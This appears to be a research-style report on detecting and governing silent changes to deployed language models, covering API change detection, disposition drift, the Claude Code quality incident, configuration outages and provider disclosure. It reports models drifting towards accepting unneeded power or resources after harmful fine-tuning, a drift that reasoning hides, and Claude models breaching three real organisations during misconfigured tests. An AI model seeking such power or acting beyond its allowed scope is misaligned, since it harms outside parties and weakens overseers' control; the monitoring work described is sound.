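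Six days is still long enough for about 1,200 extra bad answers to go out, because at 10,000 requests a day, a doubling of the bad-answer rate adds about 200 daily. The retailer could shorten the delay by reading more answers. It keeps answers about dangerous products off this chart because a single missing warning requires action.

The calculation assumes the baseline is right and staff grade the same way throughout. If the retailer replaces its grading model with a stricter one, the total will climb even though the assistant hasn't changed. A change in customers can also trigger the alarm, so the engineer next checks whether answers to the replayed questions got worse too, and whether the extra faults share a subject or a path.

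### Detecting a change from outside

If the retailer has changed nothing itself, it may suspect that the provider has. It can't inspect the provider's servers, but it can send requests through the API, the interface its software uses to call the model. Researchers have developed cheap ways to tell from the replies whether something has changed.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens to detect changes in the model. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. A small change in the model can shift all of these numbers without changing the chosen token, so tracking them can catch changes that don't appear in the text. The numbers also vary between identical requests, so comparing a single pair of replies isn't enough.

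The test sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. In the main experiments, the researchers took ten replies from each of the two versions they compared. They averaged each token's log probability within each group, then averaged the absolute differences between the two groups over all the tokens. To check whether chance could explain the result, they repeatedly shuffled the 20 replies into two new groups of ten and recalculated the average difference. If the shuffled groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the model has probably changed.

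The researchers tested this method on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned the models, removed some of their weights or added random noise. The method had an overall AUC of 0.915, meaning it would rank a real change above a non-change about 92% of the time. A test based on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, but the two methods' 95% intervals overlap considerably, so the overall gain in accuracy is uncertain. The difference in cost is much clearer, since sampling every hour for a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions. The $0.14 covers a single request an hour, so collecting enough replies for a comparison takes many hours.

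The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, where users might expect to know exactly what they were getting. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The numbers of missed changes and false alarms are therefore unknown.

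The method also needs an API that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, B3IT, that removes this requirement by using only the words the API returns.

At temperature zero, a model normally begins its reply to a given input with the same word every time, and a small change to the model is unlikely to alter that word. But for some inputs, two words are so nearly tied that tiny fluctuations in the computation decide between them. The researchers call these border inputs. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the model then gives the same word every time. To find border inputs, the researchers send many short random inputs three times each and keep those that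 produce different answers. They record 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference, then later send each input three more times and compare the new replies with the reference.

Using several inputs makes the test more reliable. When two words are equally likely, three replies will all match a quarter of the time by chance, which could look like a change. This would happen with all five inputs at once in only about one in 1,000 checks.

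On altered versions of nine small models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier method that also relied only on a model's text output needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Cheaper models cost less to check, and the average for the live endpoints in the study would be $0.52 a year. Daily checks of 53 of these endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes on eight. The provider Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public changelog, saying it would redirect requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. This is good evidence that B3IT can detect a real replacement, though such a large change is an easy test.

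A monitor's AUC doesn't determine how often it will raise false alarms in live use. With hourly tests, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year for each endpoint. Both live studies therefore used stricter rules. The log-probability study required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, and the B3IT study required a shift that lasted at least four days. These rules reduce false alarms but probably also miss small or temporary changes, so the laboratory detection results don't apply directly to live monitoring.

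### Measuring drift in dispositions

A retailer that learns its model has changed will want to know whether the model now behaves worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) proposes a way to measure changes in a model's dispositions, which are one part of its behavior. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting that an operator may switch the model off. The method asks a model a fixed set of questions before and after a change, and another language model classifies the answers.

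To separate drift from noise, Kaplan has each version answer every question twice, as the retailer's engineers can do with v41. The 30 questions about self-interest, each asked in six wordings, test whether a model declines money, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Kaplan calculates the uncertainty from the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings. The true difference between two runs of the same version is zero, and the 95% interval for these questions wrongly excluded zero for two of the 40 versions, about as often as expected.

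He also created drift of known strength by fine-tuning two small open-weight models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of harmful answers. He compared each resulting model with one fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions. This separates the effect of the harmful answers from that of fine-tuning itself, which can weaken refusals even when all the answers are correct.

On the self-interest questions, the smallest drift that could be reliably detected in Qwen3.5-9B was about 3 percentage points when the model reasoned before answering and about 6.5 to 8 points when it did not. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions helps more than improving the grader, though halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. When Kaplan finds no drift, he reports how large a drift would still be consistent with the data.

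His most important result is about a setting that operators often change. The table shows the change in the share of answers that turned down the extra power or resources.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, a tester who left reasoning on would have found no drift, although the same model was far worse with reasoning off. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift at that level. Operators using this kind of test should therefore run it with every reasoning setting customers will get.

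Kaplan tested only two models and didn't test any provider's updates. Readings of the same unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is as large as the smallest drift the method can detect. Customers of a hosted model usually can't choose the server, so small differences will be harder to interpret through an API.

### What an alarm means, and what its absence means

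A detected change may be harmless. On one endpoint in the log-probability study, the words changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Reading a model's internal numbers doesn't remove the ambiguity. Kaplan found that fine-tuning Qwen on correct medical advice shifted its internal "power-seeking" reading without making its answers about self-interest worse. That shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful advice.

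A model can also get worse while the test results stay the same. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven dispositions showed no clear change, even though the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. He also cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A test of single questions could easily miss such a shift.

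Suppose the retailer's check on its large model signals a change on 20 November, but that night's 60 fixed questions all get good answers. The engineer has no reason yet to tell customers that the assistant is worse or to assume that it is fine. She runs the full regression suite and some long conversations, and compares the results with those she stored before the change. Even if the 60 questions were a random sample of dangerous-product questions, 60 good answers would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5% on such questions, and would provide no evidence about delivery questions.

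## Why treating configuration changes as routine fails

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that the tool had become worse. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problem. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default setting, an efficiency improvement and a new line in the system prompt. All three have been reversed or fixed. None altered the model's weights, and customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

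### Three changes to Claude Code

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff and explained the change in a message inside the program.

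The tests had therefore detected the decline, but they couldn't measure whether users would accept it in return for speed. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first answered that they could change the setting themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a 6 March post in which Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had already pointed this out. Designers also made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April, after more customers complained.

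The efficiency improvement concerned Claude Code's cache. Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation with each new message, including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic caches a processed copy for a while, which makes the next message cheaper and faster, but resuming a long conversation after that copy is gone is expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme case from Cherny, in which a user returns to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour and uses up a large part of their allowance with one message.

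On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save users money by discarding old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program discarded it again on every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The altered messages also no longer matched the cache, which probably cost users more. Anthropic believes this is why some of them reached their limits sooner than expected.

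This was a change to program code, and it had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One affected how Anthropic's internal servers queued messages, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

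These idle sessions were normal for some users, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. He is an unusually heavy user, but heavy users are the most likely to notice when a programming tool gets worse.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With enough surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Opus 4.7 was released three weeks after the bug, Anthropic already knew which code was faulty, and it doesn't say how often the reviewer wrongly flags harmless code.

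The prompt change accompanied the launch of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. That model tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Evaluations during several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression from the instruction. During the investigation, engineers ran ablations on the prompt with a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

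Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how many cases each contained. If it ran 20 and reported the worst, luck could explain part of the 3% drop, although a drop in both models makes that less likely. Engineers wrote the line for Opus 4.7, but it also reached users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which didn't have the same tendency.

InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that the length limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. But the phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", are not in the line Anthropic withdrew and may come from other instructions, so the claim is weak evidence that the reversal failed.

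### How the overlap hid the causes

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Caching bug | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

A user who had chosen high effort and always started new sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April, while a colleague who kept the default and returned to old sessions would have had both lower effort and a forgetful assistant. When Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April, the colleague's assistant would still have been forgetful, and she could reasonably have concluded that effort was not the cause.

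The number of complaints was a poor guide too. None of the three changes was officially in effect from 10 to 15 April, but users who hadn't updated the program may still have had the caching bug, and others may have been complaining about the previous week.

Averages also make a fault look smaller when it affects only some sessions. Suppose that 15% of sessions include an idle hour, and that the bug lowers the success rate in those sessions from 80% to 60%. The overall rate drops by only 3 points, and an engineer who tests new sessions sees no drop. If she sorts the sessions by idle time, the 20-point drop is easy to see. For this, each complaint must include the program version, effort setting, prompt version and length of any pause.

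Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed more than 6,800 of her company's coding sessions and found that Claude had moved from studying the code before changing it to editing it straight away. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she linked the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that this change affected only the display.

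If Cherny is right, Laurenzo found a real decline but blamed the wrong change, which is easy to do when several changes arrive close together. Anthropic's explanation doesn't fully account for her dates, because changes made from 4 March onwards can't have caused a decline in February. Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking with Opus 4.6 that month, letting the model decide how long to think, so there may have been another cause.

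Users also disputed the motive, and many suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted Claude to use less. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, quotes the company's admission that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but Anthropic told Axios that the effort change had nothing to do with computing limits. Less reasoning saves both time and computing power, so the motive can't be inferred from the change alone. Reviewers can at least see what the company stands to gain from accepting lower quality if a written proposal names every expected benefit, including lower costs.

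### What Anthropic promised, and what followed

Anthropic promised several new controls in April:

- More staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
- Every change to its system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and engineers will keep measuring the effect of individual lines.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model.
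- Any change that might make Claude less capable will have a soak period, broader evaluations and a gradual rollout.
- The automated code reviewer will be able to read more of the surrounding code.
- Anthropic will explain product decisions on a dedicated X account and on GitHub.

Anthropic had made similar promises after the misrouting of 2025, when it said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. In April 2026 it could immediately confirm that the API and the servers behind it were working properly, so the earlier work may have helped. But the new faults were in the program between the user and the API, and the evaluations didn't initially reproduce them.

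In June 2026, Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with undisclosed limits on some questions about language-model research, intended to stop competitors from using the model to build rival systems. The limits could change an answer without any explanation to the user. Anthropic withdrew them after two days, and its representative Edwin Arbus later admitted that hiding them had been a mistake, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). The April promise of openness did not strictly require Anthropic to announce every restriction, but hiding one was hard to reconcile with it.

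InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code, and that one proposed change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The number of rounds doesn't measure how many faults the reviews catch. Anthropic also says that nobody has a complete picture of the code, which makes it harder to list everything a change could affect. The promised soak periods and prompt evaluations happen inside the company, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic carries them out each time.

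### Changes that escape review

In most companies, engineers store program code in a system that records each edit and runs tests on it. A prompt or a classifier's threshold may instead sit in a web form that a manager can edit without those checks. The unreviewed edits at xAI went live through this kind of gap. *Recursive Governance* proposes a register of approved prompts. Before each request to a high-risk agent, software compares the running prompt's fingerprint with the registered one and suspends the agent if they differ. It checks medium-risk agents daily and low-risk ones weekly.

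If the retailer checked weekly, its assistant could answer 70,000 requests with an unapproved prompt before the next check. Checking every request adds very little overhead, and the retailer could return to the last approved prompt instead of shutting the assistant down. The framework's simulation did not test the register. A register also would not have stopped Anthropic's length limit, because the company released it deliberately.

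Some settings have no owner. An engineer sets the temperature to 0.3 and leaves the company a year later, and nobody remembers why she chose that value. Most users never change a default, so whoever sets it decides how the product works for nearly everyone. Each default and threshold therefore needs a named owner, a recorded reason and a measure that would show it was wrong. For example, if the retailer lowers reasoning effort to save time, the owner should watch the success rate on difficult questions as well as the waiting time.

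A change made by an outside provider may not create a ticket, the internal record that normally starts a review. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it set the default effort to medium, one level lower than on Opus 5. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* points out that an app that never sets effort runs at medium on the new model without any change to its code. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 at medium matches or beats Opus 5 at high on coding and knowledge work, but that doesn't show how well it answers questions on other subjects, such as kettles.

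The same upgrade could cut answers short. Developers could turn thinking off on Opus 5 at some effort levels, but they can't on Opus 5.5, and the new model's thinking counts towards the maximum output length. A limit that was large enough before may now be too small. The retailer can reduce this risk by sending every important setting explicitly and listing its actual value in the release record, because the meaning of "default", like that of an alias, can change.

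*Recursive Governance* describes software that queries the provider every hour to check whether the model version behind a high-risk agent has changed. This check could automatically open a ticket when the version name changes, but it would miss a change the provider made under the same name.

Experiments can leave staff using a different version from the public, as happened in the Claude Code case. Engineers often control experiments with feature flags, which turn a piece of code on or off for chosen users. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, far too many to test. Staff with all the new features switched on may be testing a combination that no customer has. The retailer should always test the exact public combination, and staff should delete flags once an experiment is over.

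Test environments need the same control as live systems if anything in them can reach the outside world. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

### Small losses that add up

If the approval rule allows each change to lower the share of good answers by 1 percentage point, ten changes can lower it by 10 points. An assistant that started at 90% would then send the retailer's customers 2,000 bad answers a day instead of 1,000, even though every change followed the rule.

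The retailer can't easily see this from one release to the next, because a 1-point loss is too small to detect reliably with 500 test cases. But if the engineers compare the tenth release directly with the one before the series began, the loss is 10 points. Even if 20% of cases now flip, the margin of error is only about 3.8 points, so the same 500 cases would clearly reveal the total loss.

This works only if the retailer keeps the old release as a fixed baseline. It can then also limit the total decline, for example to 2 points below release 118 over a year. A manager who wants to give up 1 point for faster answers would know that only 1 point remained for all other changes. The measured total would still be uncertain, so the retailer should treat the limit as a signal to stop and test more rather than as an exact threshold.

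The provider may retire the old model, so the engineers should store the baseline's answers while they can still produce them. If they later change the grading model or the content policy, they need to regrade the stored answers under the new rules.

An improvement can also hide losses. If a new model scores 5 points above the baseline, five careless changes that each lose a point could erase the gain without the score falling below the baseline. After an improvement, the retailer should therefore raise the baseline to match the new release and keep checking important slices, such as dangerous products, separately.

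The loss from several changes together isn't always the sum of their separate losses. Anthropic says that its length limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes. At the retailer, one line might require short answers and another might require three alternative products in every reply. The model could still include a safety warning under either line alone, but might omit it under both. The engineers therefore have to test the complete release, even when each line has passed its own test.

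### Configuration failures at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Conventional software companies have made the same mistake with configuration, and two have described it in detail. The security company CrowdStrike released its program code in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind. But it sent out its "Rapid Response Content", files of configuration data that tell the program which suspicious behaviour to look for, quickly and widely to protect customers against new attacks.

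On 19 July 2024, a CrowdStrike configuration file crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the program supplied 20 input values, but a rule in the new file tried to use a 21st. The program read past the end of its list and crashed the computer. Earlier files had not used the 21st value, so the mismatch had done no harm. The automatic check on the new file missed the mismatch because it was based on the wrong assumption that the program would supply all 21 values.

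CrowdStrike had relied on that check, on a test from March and on the success of earlier files. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million computers. Many had to be repaired by hand. Afterwards, CrowdStrike began releasing such files in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two similar outages in 2025. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company says its engineers changed the access permissions on a database, which caused an automatic query to return duplicate entries. The duplicates doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots. The file then exceeded a fixed limit in the software on Cloudflare's network, and the software failed. A reviewer who looked only at the permissions would have had little reason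 to consider the file, because nobody had edited it.

The system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some of the rebuilds were correct. The network therefore kept recovering and failing, and engineers initially suspected an attack. As with Claude Code, intermittent symptoms misled them about the cause.

The outage on 5 December began during Cloudflare's urgent work to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Its firewall needed to inspect larger requests, and according to *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*, engineers released that change gradually. They then noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the larger size. They considered the tool unimportant and switched it off through a system that sends configuration to the whole network within seconds. This triggered an old bug, and about 28% of the web traffic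 Cloudflare handled failed for roughly 25 minutes.

Two weeks later, in *Code Orange: Fail Small* (2025), Cloudflare said it would release configuration changes in controlled stages, as it already did for software, with automatic health checks and rollback. It also planned to keep its programs running on sensible defaults when they received a bad file. These are sound remedies for both outages, but the plan alone does not show that outages have become rarer.

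A crash is easier to catch than a poor answer. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1,000 computers first, the failures would have been obvious within minutes. Catching the problem with Claude Code's length limit required a broader set of evaluations, and catching its caching bug required sessions with a long pause. An AI company that adopts staged releases for configuration will catch faults like CrowdStrike's, but it still needs good tests and soak periods to catch less obvious ones.

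### The case for changing things quickly

Most edits are harmless, and treating each one as dangerous would be expensive. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers merged more than 3,000 changes in two weeks in August 2026 to make its website and desktop app faster. The company says that none caused an incident or a rollback that affected customers. Running the retailer's full regression suite separately on 3,000 changes would cost $450,000, at the earlier estimate of $150 per run. Even if every change were harmless, tests at the 5% level would raise about 150 false alarms on average, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

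Anthropic's project still had controls. Claude wrote the changes, but people approved every one. Automatic tests rejected any change that undid an earlier gain in speed. Engineers put risky changes behind feature flags and released the riskiest to employees first. These staged releases are the clearest public sign that Anthropic uses gradual rollouts, though they concern a different product from Claude Code.

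The engineers could measure the effect of a change more precisely than prompt editors can. A computer can count processor instructions exactly, so a single test run can show whether a change has made a program slower. The quality of advice about a kettle can't be counted this way. The 3,000 changes are therefore strong evidence for reviewing small, precisely measurable edits quickly, but weaker evidence for reviewing prompt edits quickly.

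Delaying a change can also cause harm. Suppose attackers find a way to make the retailer's assistant reveal customers' addresses, and they obtain 40 an hour. If the retailer spends two days evaluating a new blocking rule, they obtain 1,920 addresses. If it releases the rule after 15 minutes of tests, they obtain ten. Even if the quick rule wrongly blocked 2% of ordinary requests, or 200 a day, most retailers would use it until they had a better one.

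### A fast path with automatic tests

The retailer can prepare a fast path for such cases, with automatic tests before release and a full review afterwards. It should limit this path to a few kinds of change, such as returning to an earlier release, switching off a tool or blocking a known attack. A prompt edit that makes answers shorter can wait for the normal process, no matter who asks for it.

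Software first checks that the blocking rule's file has the right format and that the servers can load it. It then tests the rule against the known attack, the 70 requests in the suite that the assistant must not refuse, and the 60 questions about dangerous products. At three cents a run, this costs about $4. A second person approves the exact version, and the rule goes to 10% of customers for a few minutes before everyone gets it.

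This short canary would catch a failure like CrowdStrike's, but little else. In 15 minutes, 10% of the retailer's customers send only about ten requests. If the rule wrongly blocks 2% of ordinary requests, there is only about an 18% chance that any of those ten will be wrongly blocked. The full regression suite therefore has to follow, perhaps on the next working day, while staff read a sample of the requests the rule has blocked.

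The follow-up needs a deadline. If nobody meets it, the retailer should alert a senior manager. Software shouldn't remove the rule automatically, because that would let the attackers back in. A temporary change that only improves speed can safely expire by itself.

Cloudflare's December outage also suggests limiting the fast path to the urgent change itself and giving supporting edits the same tests as the fix. Engineers gradually released the urgent change, a larger inspection size. They also switched off the testing tool, a supporting task that seemed too minor to matter, and that change reached the whole network at once.

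Emergency switches also need testing when there is no emergency. Cloudflare had used its procedure for disabling firewall rules before, but never on a rule of that type, and the bug had gone unnoticed for years. The retailer could test each of its switches once a quarter on a copy of the assistant, including those nobody has ever needed.

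## When an update requires new evaluation or public disclosure

The retailer chose its large model partly because of the provider's published safety evaluation. The provider ran those tests before the model went on sale and may since have changed the model, the filters around it or the hardware. The retailer needs to know when the published results stop applying to its customer service assistant.

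Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how much evaluation results can change over time. Language models received a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each study, only the founder's name and university varied. The September 2025 tests covered four models. A year later, their providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route used in the study. The fourth kept its name, but the extra money it gave founders from elite universities had fallen by about a fifth. The successor models showed the same bias, but its size and form differed.

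Someone relying on the 2025 audit would therefore have been right about the direction of the bias but wrong about its size. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year. Facchini also found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice of changes, and that they failed to give the promised notice in both cases that could be checked. Only one model in the comparison kept its name, which is too few to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that a model's bias can change while its name stays the same.

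An evaluation may not match the product even at launch. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that developers test a model at full precision, then compress it to reduce running costs, and rarely test the compressed version. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that a model's scores on fixed inputs can't establish how a product built on it will behave.

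*Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows, with a proof and experiments, that passing tests of its visible answers can't guarantee that a model will still behave as intended after a later update. This doesn't mean that ordinary updates usually do damage, but it is a good reason to repeat safety tests after a change to the weights.

### What providers disclose

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of what AI companies tell outsiders about changes after release. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that serve other companies' models, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI.

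The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, notice before retirement and the link between a safety evaluation and the model on sale. The hosts get four questions of their own. One person scored everything using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a quotation for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores and whether similar evidence had received similar scores. This audit is useful but weaker than having a second person score the companies independently.

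The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere's 22 points gave it a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four.

The average score is less informative than the scores on individual questions, because it gives a machine-readable changelog the same weight as linking a model to its safety tests.

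| What outsiders can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a fixed snapshot that customers can request | 5 of 9 |
| A table showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
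| A way to match a served response to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |

Most changelogs cover launches and prices. Only three or four of the nine providers (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in the behaviour of existing models. None of the seven providers with a chatbot discloses which model snapshot the chatbot runs.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document for the launch, doesn't identify the snapshot behind its test results. It reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while OpenAI's API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic came closest to linking results to a released version. Its card for Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.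 Those figures are useful as cautious upper limits, but they don't describe the version that customers use.

Even with a perfectly labelled evaluation, a customer would still have to trust the model name that the provider returns. The host Replicate offers a stronger identifier for each deployment, a code computed from its contents, much like the retailer's prompt fingerprints. An evaluator can use it to check later for the same version. Providers therefore seem to lack such links between evaluations and deployed versions more by choice than because of a technical limit, although a company with secret weights and many server types would find Replicate's method harder to copy.

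A zero on this scorecard means that outsiders couldn't find the evidence, though the provider may keep excellent records internally. The study measured disclosure and didn't count silent updates, so it can't show how often providers make them.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty. A capability trigger fires when a change moves benchmark scores or refusals past a set limit, or gives the model a new dangerous ability. The provider must then fully re-evaluate the system. A drift trigger fires when answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount, and the provider must update its documentation. A component trigger fires when the provider modifies a part such as a system prompt, classifier, route or tool, and the provider must log the change publicly within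 a fixed time.

The scheme's numerical limits have not been set, so any test of it involves some guesswork. The table shows how it would apply to Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code, the hypothetical chatbot's higher classifier threshold, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

| Change | Capability trigger | Drift trigger | Component trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit: Claude Code's length limit, April 2026 | Probably not; the largest reported drop was 3% | Probably, because replies became shorter | Yes |
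| Classifier change: recall falls from 95% to 90% | Depends on the limit | Probably not, since 0.05% of outcomes change | Yes |
| New snapshot: GPT-4o, April 2025 | Probably not, because the usual tests looked good | Only if the fixed prompts invite flattery | No, if only the weights changed |

The component trigger does well on the first two. If Anthropic had logged its length limit on 16 April, users who noticed worse answers that week would have known of a possible cause and when it was introduced. They could not have learned from the log whether the limit did harm, but it could have kept them from blaming other changes.

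The length limit would probably set off the drift trigger simply because shorter replies look different from longer ones, whether or not they leave anything out. Harmlessly shortening every answer could produce a large measured drift, while omitting a safety warning from one answer in 2,000 would barely change the measurement. Drift is a reason to look at the answers, like the share of changed outcomes that the retailer calculates after a policy revision.

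GPT-4o is the hardest case because the list of components includes prompts, classifiers and tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens), but not weights. A new snapshot can therefore be caught only by one of the other two triggers, and both depend on somebody having chosen the right test questions. Logging every change to the weights as well would be a simple fix. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that providers could tune their systems to a known set of test prompts while behaviour drifts on other prompts. They suggest changing the test prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones.

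### An audit with four probes

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a second study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing documentation from a different sample of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 met the study's full standard, which requires a named version of the tested model, a version identifier in the API, and an explanation of which changes lead to new tests or narrow the old safety claims.

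The researchers also ran four small experiments on live systems. One examined cases where a model steers the user towards something safer instead of refusing a risky request or simply answering it. Counting refusals would not detect a change in this behaviour. Another compared endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model that many companies host. A third compared languages within one deployment, and the fourth repeated the same prompts for 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied in each comparison.

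These experiments can't show what caused the differences because no public document links each endpoint to a tested version. Two DeepSeek endpoints might differ because one host compressed the weights or added a filter. A difference between English and another language may have existed since launch rather than come from an update. Over 30 days, a provider might have replaced the model or only moved it to different hardware. Without such a document, the researchers also can't say which differences the original evaluation covered.

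*The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that about one in ten refusals on one route to a model cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" instruction that didn't appear in the logged system prompt. This never happened on another route to the same model. The model may have invented the instruction, or a hidden layer on the first route may have added it, and a customer can't tell which.

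Developers face the same problem in ordinary work. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), a post on Google's forum, a developer asks whether the company had replaced the model. The developer had kept the same settings since April, but scores for short audio clips had become less consistent. The report is unconfirmed, and the inconsistency could have another cause. The kind of change detector described earlier might have confirmed a change, but only Google could have explained it.

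### Which changes the law reaches

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed rules on updates. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, is for developers of the most capable models, which could cause society-wide harm. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

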